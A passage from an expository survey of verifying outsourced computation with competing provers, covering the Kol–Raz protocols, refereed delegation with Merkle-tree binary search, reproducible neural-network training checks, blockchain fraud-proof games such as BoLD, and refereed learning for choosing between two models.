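- m = 5, since 20⁴ is only 160,000 but 20⁵ is 3.2 million.
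- The field needs at least 12mh³ = 12 · 5 · 8,000 = 480,000 elements, so each takes 19 bits.
- Every reply polynomial has total degree below 6mh² = 12,000.

Two different polynomials of this degree agree at fewer than 12,000 of the 480,000 points, or 1 in 40. The verifier never picks certain points, such as 0 and 1, so the bound on the error is slightly higher. Kol and Raz double the 1/40 to be safe, which gives an error of at most 1/h = 1/20.

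The number of bits exchanged is d times a power of log s, but at this size that power is very large. Kol and Raz bound every reply polynomial at 6mh² coefficients. This bound holds for the polynomials in one variable but not for Tₖ, which has two. With these parameters, the degree of Tₖ can reach 190 in r and 7,600 in t, which allows almost 1.5 million coefficients. All the Tₖ for one layer can take about 19 megabytes, while a list of every gate value in the circuit would fit in 64 kilobytes.

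For the circuit in the last section, with a billion wires and 100 layers, the one-round protocol can take about 20 gigabytes. The single-prover protocol needed 400 kilobytes, but it took 1,500 rounds. The extra factor is still only a power of log s, so for much larger circuits the one-round protocol takes less data than listing the gate values. With 2⁶⁰ wires, the Tₖ take about 7 gigabytes per layer, while the list would take 72 million gigabytes. The result concerns how the amount of data grows with circuit size, and nobody would use the protocol in this form to check a circuit with a million wires.

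### Lowering the error without more rounds

An error of 1/20 is too high for most purposes. The verifier can lower it by running many copies of the protocol in parallel, with fresh random coins for each, and accepting the output that most copies give. Kol and Raz cite *Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) for such a method.

A liar gains nothing by coordinating its lies across copies, even though it sees its questions for all of them before it replies. The honest prover answers each copy separately, and the secret places in different copies are independent. Once the liar's replies are fixed, each copy therefore succeeds or fails independently of the rest. A majority of wrong copies is no more likely than if each copy were independently wrong with probability 1/20. With 21 copies, a majority is at least 11, and the probability that this many are wrong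 is at most about 1 in a billion.

Repetition multiplies the communication by 21. A larger field requires less communication than repetition if the verifier knows x and can compute the extension itself. With 2⁶¹ − 1 elements instead of 480,000, each number takes 61 bits instead of 19, so the communication roughly triples. The error probability falls to less than 1 in 10¹⁴, because a false polynomial still agrees with the true one at fewer than 12,000 places.

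### Keeping each prover's questions private

The one-round protocol works only if neither prover learns the other's questions before replying. Kol and Raz therefore assume that the verifier has a private channel to each prover and that the provers do not communicate. In the 1988 game, by contrast, the verifier has no secrets, and the provers need to know each other's moves to reply to them.

The small example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the lying curve prover finds out that the other prover's line starts at 15. It solves 2t² − t = 15 and gets t = 3 and t = 6, so the verifier must be about to test it at one of these places. It sends

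5t² + 6t + 14.

The values at t = 0 and t = 1 are 14 and 8, which add up to 5 in this field, matching the false claim. The value at both 3 and 6 is 9, the same as for the true polynomial, so the test succeeds. The verifier then compares the sum of 5 with the line prover's claim of 4 and concludes that the honest prover has lied.

In the full protocol, a curve prover who learns z_d can do the same at the first check. It finds the value ζ_d at which its curve Z_d passes through z_d, and adds r − ζ_d to the correct polynomial U_d(r). The resulting polynomial is correct only at ζ_d. The verifier accepts it and then almost always rejects the honest prover's next polynomial. The circuit's depth does not affect this attack.

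An honest prover follows the protocol and so doesn't pass its questions on, but someone could still intercept them. If the verifier sends the questions over a public network, it has to encrypt them. With ordinary encryption, the guarantee holds only against liars who can't break the encryption, whereas the protocol itself tolerates liars with unlimited computing power. The questions only have to stay secret until both replies have arrived, because the liar can't change its reply after that. The verifier must draw new questions for the next computation.

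The protocol also works with more than two provers if the verifier gives every pair its own questions and runs all the pairs at once. Even if the liars share everything they receive, in a game between a liar and an honest prover, none of the other liars has seen the honest prover's questions. With n provers, an honest one plays n − 1 games and loses at least one with probability at most (n − 1)ε, so the verifier needs a smaller ε than with two provers.

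### The protocol of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum

Canetti and colleagues independently found a similar one-round protocol for a client that hands a computation to two or more servers, at least one of which is honest. Like Kol and Raz, they build on techniques from Goldwasser and colleagues and from Feige and Kilian.

Their protocol covers log-space uniform circuits, which are so regular that a program with very little memory can generate their description. Kol and Raz allow any circuit, but their verifier may then need time polynomial in the circuit's size. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), states the result for log-space uniform circuits in NC, the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and depth at most a power of log n. For such circuits, a factor of d in the communication is small.

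Kol and Raz emphasise that using two servers instead of one reduces the number of rounds and the amount of communication, while Canetti and colleagues emphasise stronger soundness. All known one-round protocols with a single server and a short proof were only computationally sound, so a server with enough computing power could cheat. With two servers, one of them honest, the guarantee is statistical and holds however powerful the dishonest server is.

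Kol and Raz write that they had learned of a similar one-round result by Canetti and colleagues, whom they also credit with independently proposing to delegate computation to competing clouds. They don't acknowledge any overlap for protocols with more than one round.

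## Fewer bits through more rounds, and a faster verifier

With more than one round, the verifier doesn't have to check every layer of the circuit. It can first look for a short stretch of layers in which the provers begin to disagree, and then run the one-round protocol on that stretch alone. The main theorem of Kol and Raz says how much this saves. For a circuit of size s and depth d, and for any number of rounds r from 1 to log₂ d, their protocol exchanges

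d^(1/r) · (a power of log s)

bits. The error probability is still at most 1/log₂ s, and the verifier still reads no more than one value of the input's extension.

### Finding the layers where the provers part ways

The circuit can be drawn with its input at the bottom and its output at the top. An honest prover knows the input and a competing prover usually has no reason to dispute it, so the two agree at the bottom and disagree at the top. There must then be a layer where they agree directly below one where they disagree.

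To compare the provers at layer i, the verifier uses the same curve Zᵢ and secret point zᵢ as in the one-round protocol. The line prover receives zᵢ and replies with one number, the value of the layer's extension at that point. The curve prover must not learn zᵢ, so it replies with a polynomial for the whole curve, which the verifier evaluates at zᵢ. If the two values are equal, both are correct, because one came from the honest prover.

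Let k be 2·d^(1/r), with the root rounded up. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier compares the provers at k evenly spaced layers, including the input and the output.
2. If they agree at the output, it accepts their answer. If they disagree at the input, it reads the true value of the input's extension at that point, sees which prover is lying and accepts the other's answer.
3. Otherwise it picks two neighbouring layers from its list, such that the provers agree at the lower one and disagree at the upper one. In the next round it compares them at k layers between these two.
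4. After r − 1 such rounds, at most k layers remain. In the last round, the verifier runs the one-round protocol on this slice as if it were a circuit of its own. The agreed value at the bottom replaces the value of the input's extension, and the two conflicting values at the top replace the two claimed outputs.

A liar may tell the truth at some layers and lie at others in any pattern. This only creates more places where agreement turns into disagreement, and the verifier needs to find just one. With two or more rounds, the verifier has to read x only if the provers disagree about it.

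For a circuit with a million layers, the numbers are:

| Rounds r | Factor d^(1/r) | Layers compared in each search round | Layers left for the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | No search | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | About 500 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | About 25 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

The slices in the last column are shorter than the theorem requires. Each search round with k evenly spaced layers shrinks the range by a factor of about k, but the proof relies only on a factor of k/2.

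The search requires little data. Suppose the circuit has a million layers and 2³⁰ wires, or about a billion. Comparing the provers at one layer takes roughly a kilobyte, while the one-round protocol can take about 200 megabytes per layer, so checking every layer in one round could take 200 terabytes. With three rounds, the search takes about half a megabyte and the last round about 5 gigabytes. That is still far more than the roughly 60 megabytes needed for a plain list of all the gate values. The saving in time over a single prover is larger. At 15 rounds per layer, the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues would need 15 million rounds, which is almost nine days of waiting at 50 milliseconds per round.

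With enough rounds, the total is only a power of log s, however deep the circuit is. Since d^(1/r) equals 2 to the power (log₂ d)/r, choosing r close to (log d)/(log log s) reduces this factor to about log s. In the example, five rounds are enough to narrow the search to two adjacent layers, and further rounds can't make the slice any shorter.

### A verifier that doesn't read the circuit

The verifier in this protocol may still need time polynomial in s, because it has to know how the gates are wired. If it has x, it could often evaluate the circuit itself in that time.

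Kol and Raz observe that only one check per layer involves the wiring. In that check, the verifier multiplies two values from the next layer by a weight, β̃ᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁), and compares the product with a value from the line prover. The weight at a random point can depend on every gate in the layer. The verifier can make all the other checks in time polynomial in log s, without knowing the circuit.

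The solution is to have the provers supply the weights. This works for log-space uniform circuits, whose wiring is very regular. The restriction is mild, since such circuits of polynomial size can carry out every polynomial-time computation. A program can compute their weights with memory proportional to log s. With a billion wires, the three points zᵢ, w₀ and w₁ together take 462 bits, so the question about the weight is very short. Answering it takes little memory even relative to its length, which makes it a PSPACE problem, and Feige and Kilian had shown that two competing provers can settle any such problem in one round.

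The simplest version adds two rounds. After the last round of the main protocol, the verifier sends the points to both provers and asks for the weights. If the provers agree, the weights are right. If they disagree about some of the weights, the verifier picks one of those weights and uses a second competing-provers protocol to find out which prover is lying about it.

Folding these steps into round r is harder, because the points would tell each prover where the verifier is about to test it. Kol and Raz get around this by asking each prover only about what it already knows:

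- The curve prover knows w₀ and w₁, and it knows the curve on which zᵢ lies. It sends the weights for all points of that curve.
- The line prover knows zᵢ, and it knows the line on which the pair (w₀, w₁) lies. It sends the weights for all points of that line.

The verifier knows both secret places, so it can pick out the one weight that both replies contain and compare the two versions.

That leaves the dispute protocol, whose questions depend on which weight the provers will disagree about and on the two values they will claim. The verifier can't know this before it has their replies, so it prepares questions for every possible dispute. Each prover receives the questions for all disputes that are possible given what it already knows. It could have made up such questions itself, so it learns nothing new from them. Once the replies are in, the verifier looks only at the dispute that has arisen.

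The number of possible disputes per layer is a power of log s, so the theorem's bound on communication still holds, and the error probability at most doubles. But in the example, the field has more than two million elements, and a prover has to consider every position on its curve or line together with every pair of claimed values, which makes more than 10¹⁹ sets of questions per layer. Anyone running the protocol would do better to accept the two extra rounds.

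The verifier can also save time by drawing curves and points only for the layers it uses, which number at most about d^(1/r)·log d. Drawing them for every layer in advance would take time proportional to d. The verifier can wait because the questions for different layers don't depend on each other. Its running time is then d^(1/r) times a power of log s, not counting the time to compute a value of the input's extension if it has to do that itself.

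### What the honest provers have to do

The theorem promises that the honest provers need only time polynomial in s, though it doesn't name the exponent.

Feige and Kilian designed their dispute protocol for provers with unlimited power. Even for a computation with memory log s, their honest provers might need more than polynomial time in s. Kol and Raz therefore replace it with their own one-round protocol, applied to a second circuit that computes the disputed weight. Any computation with so little memory has a circuit of size polynomial in s whose depth is only a power of log s, so the one-round protocol is efficient on it. The wiring of this second circuit is simple enough for the verifier to compute its weights without help. Otherwise the verifier would need a third protocol to settle disputes about those weights.

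### Two players who each hold half the input

Kol and Raz also use their protocol to connect two questions about the limits of computation. Two players, Alice and Bob, who each know half of the input, can jointly play the verifier using one extra field element. The protocol therefore has consequences for communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute a function f of their separate inputs. Alice and Bob each hold n bits and have unlimited computing power, so only the messages count. Without help, Alice can always send Bob all n of her bits, and for some functions they can't do much better.

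Aaronson and Wigderson proposed giving them two competing provers who know both halves, and counting every bit that any of the four parties sends.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether they are both free on some day in the next n days. On their own, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they may toss coins and make occasional mistakes. With competing provers, the one who says yes names a day, and Alice and Bob check it. Naming one of a million days takes 20 bits. If they aren't both free that day, the answer is no, since an honest prover would have named a day that worked.

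A single prover can also help, though sometimes much less. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson gave a protocol with one untrusted prover for the Inner Product function, which concerns the number of positions where both strings have a 1. The protocol takes about √n · log n bits, and an earlier lower bound by Klauck shows that this is close to the best possible when the prover must speak before the players toss their coins. Shallow circuits can count such positions, so by the theorem of Kol and Raz, two competing provers need only a power of log n bits in a single round, which is far less for large n.

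The theorem links lower bounds for protocols to lower bounds for circuits. If a circuit of size s and depth d computes f, then f has an r-round protocol that uses d^(1/r) times a power of log s bits. A proof that every r-round protocol for f needs more bits would therefore show that no circuit of that size and depth computes f.

Problems in the class NC, which many processors working in parallel can solve very fast, have circuits of size s polynomial in n and depth d at most a power of log n. The one-round protocol for these problems therefore takes only a power of log n bits. If every one-round protocol for f needs more bits than any power of log n, f is not in NC.

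With about (log n)/(log log n) rounds, the same reasoning covers circuits of polynomial size and any depth. If f needs more bits than any power of log n with that many rounds, it has no polynomial-size circuits. If f were also in NP, this would prove P ≠ NP. Aaronson and Wigderson had already obtained protocols with few bits for every problem in P, but the number of rounds was a power of log n. Their one-round result covered only problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

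This approach lets one study a single set of short questions and a single set of short replies instead of reasoning about every possible arrangement of gates. However, the implication holds in only one direction. A function outside NC may still have a protocol that uses few bits, because the players and provers are allowed unlimited computation.

### How far the lower bounds have come

Researchers don't yet have good lower bounds even for models that look much weaker. Strong bounds do exist for the Merlin–Arthur model, in which a single prover has to speak before the players toss coins. For example, *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) gives a function on inputs of length n for which Merlin–Arthur protocols need roughly n^(1/12) communication, although a quantum protocol without a prover needs only about (log n)^3.

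The problem becomes much harder when the order is reversed, as in the Arthur–Merlin model, where the prover sees the coin tosses before it speaks. Alice and Bob can essentially simulate this model with competing provers by ignoring the one who argues for no, so a lower bound for competing provers would have to overcome the difficulties of this simpler model too. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) listed Arthur–Merlin among the simplest models for which nobody could prove a lower bound above logarithmic. *A Hierarchy for Constant Communication Complexity* (2025) still called such bounds notoriously hard and identified only one known general method, which gives at most the logarithm of the communication the players would need without a prover.

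Communication bounds have been more successful at showing which proof methods will fail. Aaronson and Wigderson used them to show that many methods based on low-degree extensions, including the one behind sum-check, cannot settle P versus NP on their own. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) extends this line of work.

Circuit lower bounds improved quickly in late 2026, but by other routes. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that in October the best bounds on the size of general circuits for an explicit function were still 3.1n and, in a recent preprint, 3.5n. On 24 November, OpenAI posted an AI-written paper on matrix multiplication. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that the paper also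 contains the first bound that grows faster than n. The bound is n times a power of log n, and it applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the bound transfers to ordinary circuits with two inputs per gate.

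This is much weaker than a bound for NC, which allows circuits of any polynomial size. Element distinctness is in NC, because a shallow circuit can sort the list and compare adjacent entries.

A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can't compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) describes this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. But algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, so the result doesn't rule out small Boolean circuits, which can work on the individual bits of a number. The communication approach also doesn't seem to have played a part in this wave of results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's October results in theoretical computer science, lists no title about NC or about communication with provers.

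After the result on the permanent, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. A proof that P ≠ NP would put the hardest problems in NP outside log-space uniform NC, because everything in that class is also in P. It would not settle whether every problem in P can be solved fast in parallel, but a strong one-round bound for a single function in P would show that some can't.

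## Finding the first step where two computations differ

The protocols of Kol and Raz are secure against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power, but they work on circuits and can require gigabytes of communication. If the verifier can rely on cryptography, a few kilobytes are enough to settle a dispute about an ordinary program. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives such a protocol, which also needs only one honest prover. This approach is called refereed delegation.

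### A binary search over hashes

A machine's state is everything in its memory and registers. If two provers run the same program from the same starting state and get different results, some step must have taken them from the same state to different ones. The verifier has to find that step and execute it.

A state can take gigabytes, so the provers send hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) requires that an algorithm running for time t find such a pair with probability at most t²/2ⁿ, where n sets the level of security. For n = 256, an algorithm that runs for 2⁸⁰ steps (about 10²⁴) succeeds with probability at most about 1 in 10²⁹.

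Each prover arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree so that it can later reveal a small part of a state. It cuts the state into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a block belongs to a root, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. For a state with a million blocks, the prover sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes each along with the block.

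For a program that runs for a million steps, the protocol works as follows:

1. Both provers run the program and send the root of the final state. If the roots are equal, the verifier accepts the result.
2. Otherwise, the verifier asks both for the root after step 500,000. If they agree there, it continues with the second half of the run, and if not, with the first half.
3. It keeps halving the range until the provers agree on one state and disagree on the next. This takes at most 20 comparisons, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
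4. The provers reveal the few blocks of the agreed state that the next step reads or changes. The verifier checks them against the root, executes the step, computes the new root and rejects any prover whose root is different.

If the liar's run goes wrong at step 700,000, for example, the provers agree at 500,000, disagree at 750,000 and agree at 625,000. One prover is honest, so any root they agree on is right, and the verifier always executes the disputed step from a correct state. During the search, each prover sends only 640 bytes.

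This protocol works for any program, and an honest prover only has to run the program and hash some of its states. The verifier's questions contain no secrets, so the provers may watch the whole exchange. However, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the running time, and a dishonest prover who found two states with the same root could cheat in step 4.

Canetti and colleagues adapted the protocol to x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs, and built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs. They tested it with several settings on live cloud servers and judged it practical for both the servers and the client.

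### Training and running neural networks

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, applies the same idea to machine learning. Eight of its nine authors work for Gensyn, whose business is outsourced machine learning, so they have an interest in the method's success.

The state of a neural network in training consists of its weights and the optimizer's data. Hashing the state of Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, takes about 15 seconds on the computer that Arun and colleagues used. Provers therefore hash only some of the states, and the search has two phases.

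The first phase finds the training step at which the provers diverge. Each prover saves N checkpoints during training and sends all their hashes at once. The verifier finds the first interval in which the provers diverge, and they run that interval again with N finer checkpoints, until a single training step remains. The share of the training that they have to repeat is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

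With 20 checkpoints per level this is under 6%, and with 100 it is about 1%. But more checkpoints need more storage. For Llama-8B, 20 take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes. With 100 checkpoints per level, three levels are enough for a million training steps.

In the second phase, the verifier looks inside that step, which is a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the provers hash a record of its type, inputs and output. The verifier finds the first record that differs between the provers. If they disagree about the type of operation, the verifier looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the verifier checks where the input came from. The verifier has to do the calculation itself only if they disagree about the output. This calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the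 model.

This method works only if honest provers get the same result down to the last bit. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums differently, so two honest provers could get different hashes, and the verifier would then reject one of them as dishonest.

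Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions within each sum and lets the GPU work on different sums in parallel. Their introduction puts the extra time for large matrix products at under 30%, but their benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. For whole models, the extra time was:

| Model and GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
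| Llama-1B, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-1B, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-8B, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |

Training Llama-1B with two provers therefore takes about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary training run on A100s, and about 9.5 times on T4s. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof, which needs no honest prover, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task.

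Srivastava and colleagues had previously tried another way to make results reproducible, in which provers calculate at higher precision and record how they rounded. According to Arun and colleagues, this method takes only 20–40% longer for the language model GPT-2, but produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step.

RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per prover, while developers now often train large models at lower precision on many GPUs. Arun and colleagues also warn that provers who rent from the same data centre may fail together.

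Refereed delegation at least doubles the work, because two provers run the same program. This duplication is unnecessary if honest workers can check each other's results with little computation. With the method in *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026), hardly more than one honest worker on average executes each task, even if most workers are dishonest.

### Disputes that anyone can join

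On a blockchain such as Ethereum, many computers repeat every operation, so computing there is expensive. Optimistic rollups are separate chains that carry out transactions and post the results to Ethereum. If nobody disputes a result within about a week, Ethereum accepts it. If someone does, Ethereum acts as the verifier in a binary search for the first step where the two computations differ. Everything on Ethereum is public, so it couldn't ask private questions as Kol and Raz's verifier does, but the binary search doesn't need them.

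*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false result accepted on Arbitrum, a large rollup, could steal about $10 billion. In principle, one honest party can prevent this, but the attacker can join the dispute under many names.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an attacker could have delayed Arbitrum's original protocol, in which two parties at a time played a binary search. Each party had a clock of about a week, because an attacker might be able to keep an honest party's moves off Ethereum for that long, so one match could take two weeks. Suppose that one of ten accomplices backs a false result and the other nine back the right one. The nine play against the false result's backer one at a time, losing on purpose and as slowly as possible, before an honest party gets its turn. The dispute then takes about 20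 weeks. For this reason, Arbitrum admitted only a fixed group of well-known parties.

Running all matches at once would avoid this delay, but an honest party could run out of money before it won and got its costs back.

BoLD, which replaced the old protocol on Arbitrum in February 2025, runs all disputes at once and limits what they cost the honest side. Parties commit to the whole history of the computation, as in Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, so nobody can back the correct result and then lose on purpose. One deposit on the correct result is enough for all honest parties, and any of them can make the next move. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim opposes it. A false claim gains time only while something delays the honest reply. The correct result therefore wins within two challenge periods, or about two weeks, regardless of the number of false claims.

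To keep an attacker from exhausting the honest side, BoLD requires a deposit for every false claim and can use confiscated deposits to repay honest parties. Alvarez and colleagues define the *resource ratio* as the attacker's costs divided by the extra costs the attack imposes on the honest side. In the simplest version of BoLD, answering a false claim costs at most a fixed amount, so a larger deposit raises the ratio.

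The version on Arbitrum has three levels, because hashing every state of a long computation would take too much work. The parties first find a disputed block of transactions, then a range of steps, and finally a single step. An attacker's deposits at one level can force the honest side to make deposits at the next, so deposits must be larger at the coarser levels. Arbitrum's documentation recommends 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for posting a result, and 555 and 79 ETH for the two finer levels. With these deposits, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar of defence. Raising this ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, worth $2.56 billion at the time.

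Against an attacker with $1 billion, the honest side therefore needs about $155 million, though many honest parties can pool their money. Nehab and colleagues, who designed the rival protocol Dave, object that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds could exhaust those funds and win.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates how much a single level would help if a short cryptographic proof settled the last step. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the deposit per claim and P the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the honest side needs at most

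(T/B)·P + B,

including its own deposit. This is smallest for B = √(TP), which gives 2√(TP). If the attacker has 3 million ETH and P is 1.3 ETH, the deposit is about 2,000 ETH and the honest side needs about 4,000 ETH, or 1/750 of the attacker's budget.

In Dave, the cost of defence grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget. But Shoup, who co-authored BoLD, points out that a single false claim with Dave's suggested deposit of 3 ETH can delay the result by 1.75 days.

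Shoup also proposes a hybrid in which the honest side gives a cryptographic proof of the entire result once it faces about ten false claims. By the post's April 2025 estimates, the honest side would never need more than 1.8 ETH. Proving every result in advance would make disputes unnecessary, but could cost about $14 million a year. Proofs are affordable here because an hour of Arbitrum's transactions is a small computation compared with training a large neural network.

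Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited for protocols that schedule new disputes according to earlier outcomes. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) therefore has the honest party face its challengers in rounds that roughly double in size, so a thousand challengers take about ten rounds. The rewards from each round pay for the deposits in the next, so the honest party needs only a fixed amount of its own money.

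### Paying provers to be honest

Deposits deter false claims, but someone still has to check the results. According to *Looking for Attention* (2025), optimistic rollups depend on at least one honest party who watches diligently and has enough reason to start a dispute. Checking costs money and earns nothing as long as nobody cheats, so people have less reason to check when deposits deter cheating well.

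Kong and colleagues assume only that two provers each want to earn as much as possible, not that either is honest. Each prover reports its answer, its running time and a Merkle root for the whole run. If the reports match, the verifier pays both a modest fee. If not, it searches for the first step where the runs differ, pays the winner a much larger reward and gives the loser nothing.

Suppose the fee is 10, the reward is 100 and the computation costs 4. Two provers who agree to send the same made-up report get 10 each for no work. But either could secretly do the computation, win the dispute and make 96. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither prover could gain by switching strategy. The verifier then only has to compare two reports. An honest prover makes a profit even if the other behaves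 irrationally, although its work increases by a factor of log S, where S is the memory the program uses.

The proof assumes that the provers can't make a binding agreement to share their earnings. If they could, or if they had the same owner, they could stage a dispute. Both would use the same false state early in the run and differ only at a later step, which only one of them would execute correctly. The verifier would find that step, pay out 100 and accept a wrong answer.

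Rewards on blockchains have a similar weakness. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, consider a cheater who posts a false result and loses a deposit when someone challenges it. If only one challenger gets a reward, an accomplice of the cheater can challenge the result too and try to win the money back. Whether an honest challenger can at least cover its costs depends on who decides which challenge counts as first:

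- If the cheater sells first place, the accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment stays within the group. Honest challengers lose what they spent on checking.
- If the producers of Ethereum's blocks sell it, competing bids use up the winner's profit, so checking still doesn't pay.
- If the order is random, each of N challengers wins with probability 1/N, so the reward has to grow with N.

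BoLD has a milder form of this problem. An attacker can copy an honest party's move, submit it first and collect the repayment. Alvarez and colleagues therefore designed the protocol so that repeating a move costs much less than making it first.

Lee and colleagues prefer to split the reward equally among all successful challengers. Let D be the deposit and α the share of it that the protocol pays out, destroying the rest. Checking costs each challenger at most c, and a share φ of the N challengers are accomplices. Honest challengers don't lose money if αD/N is at least c. The cheater's group loses at least a share η of the deposit if φα is at most 1 − η. Both conditions hold if

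Nc/D ≤ α ≤ (1 − η)/φ,

where α can't exceed 1.

Suppose the deposit is 100, checking costs 1, and 8 of 20 challengers are accomplices. For the cheater's group to lose at least 80, α must be between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.5, each challenger gets 2.5, so the accomplices recover 20 and the group loses exactly 80. With 60 challengers and the same share of accomplices, α would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of challengers here too.

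The model also assumes that fewer than half of the challengers are accomplices, which is stronger than assuming that at least one is honest. If an attacker can enter under thousands of names, each honest challenger's share of the reward may no longer cover the cost of checking.

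## Choosing the better of two models with one honest prover

With refereed delegation, a customer can confirm that a company trained a model exactly as agreed, but the model may still be bad. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that the company may have used skewed data, and that a model can perform poorly even if the data and the training were flawless. To judge the model itself, someone has to compare its answers with the correct ones, which can be expensive.

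Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, study how a verifier, which they call the learner, can choose the more accurate of two models with the help of two provers, one of them honest. Suppose the models make predictions about proteins. The learner can run both models on any protein, but finding out which prediction is right takes a laboratory experiment, such as imaging the frozen protein with an electron microscope. The provers could be the two companies that sell the models.

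### What counts as a good choice

Let f(x) be the truth for an input x, and let h₀ and h₁ be the two models. The inputs follow some probability distribution, and a model's loss L(h) is its average error on them. With *zero-one loss*, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so L(h) is the probability of a wrong answer. At the end, the learner names one model, h_ρ. In an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol, this choice satisfies

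L(h_ρ) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does.

If the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs, a learner with α = 1 and η = 0.01 may end up with a model that is wrong on 2%. With α = 1.1 and η = 0, the limit is 1.1%. If the better model instead makes one mistake per million inputs, the first guarantee still permits an error rate of about 1%, while the second permits only 1.1 mistakes per million.

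### Exposing a liar with one measurement

If an additive error η is acceptable, the learner can draw random inputs and ask both provers for the true value of each. It accepts every value on which they agree. If they disagree, the learner picks one disputed input, measures its true value, and accepts every value reported by the prover who was right about that input.

For η = 0.01 and β = 0.05, about 60,000 random inputs are enough. A learner without provers might have to do 60,000 experiments, but with two provers it does at most one. With n provers it needs at most n − 1 experiments, which is also the limit on the number of games in the 1988 elimination method.

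The method requires repeated measurements to give exactly the same result. If two laboratories measure the same protein and get slightly different results, the learner's own measurement may contradict the honest prover. Rounding errors cause the same problem when provers train a neural network on different GPUs. The learner could ignore small differences, but a dishonest prover could then falsify its values by amounts within that tolerance.

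The provers still have to do experiments, but they can avoid most of them by skipping the inputs on which the models agree, since both models are equally right or wrong there. Let S be the set of inputs on which the models differ. If the models' losses differ by more than η, S must contain more than a fraction η of all inputs. The learner can therefore draw inputs, run both models on them, and ask the provers only about those in S.

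To see how many inputs from S it needs, suppose that the models answer yes or no, so exactly one of them is right on each input in S. Let a be the probability that only the better model is wrong, b the probability that only the worse one is, and c the probability that both are. If the worse model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then

b + c > (1 + ε)(a + c), and therefore b > (1 + ε)a.

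So the better model is wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of S. This bound is a third for ε = 1 and 47.6% for ε = 0.1. To distinguish these shares from one half with 95% confidence, the learner needs 54 inputs from S for ε = 1 and about 2,650 for ε = 0.1, however rare such inputs are.

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the learner runs both models on roughly three million inputs. An honest prover does about 2,650 experiments, and the learner does at most one.

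### Sampling inputs that the learner can't find

If the models differ on one input in a trillion, the learner has to draw about a trillion inputs to find one in S. A prover that knows S could supply some, but a dishonest prover would send only inputs on which the model it favours is right. Measuring the true values on those inputs wouldn't expose this, because every value the prover reported would be correct. Comparing the provers' samples wouldn't help either, since even two honest provers would send different random samples.

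Canetti and colleagues therefore let the learner make the random choice. The learner fixes an order for the inputs, draws a random number i between 1 and the size of S, and asks for the i-th input in S. This question has only one right answer, which the learner can check if it can count the members of S.

The tool for counting is the *certified sum*. The inputs are strings of d bits, and the learner checks one prover's count as follows:

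1. The prover states the size of S and how many of its members start with 0 and how many with 1.
2. The learner checks that the two numbers add up to the total and shows them to the other prover, who points to one that is wrong.
3. The first prover splits that number again according to the next bit, and the other prover again points to a wrong part.
4. After d rounds only one input is left. The learner runs both models on it and sees whether it belongs to S.

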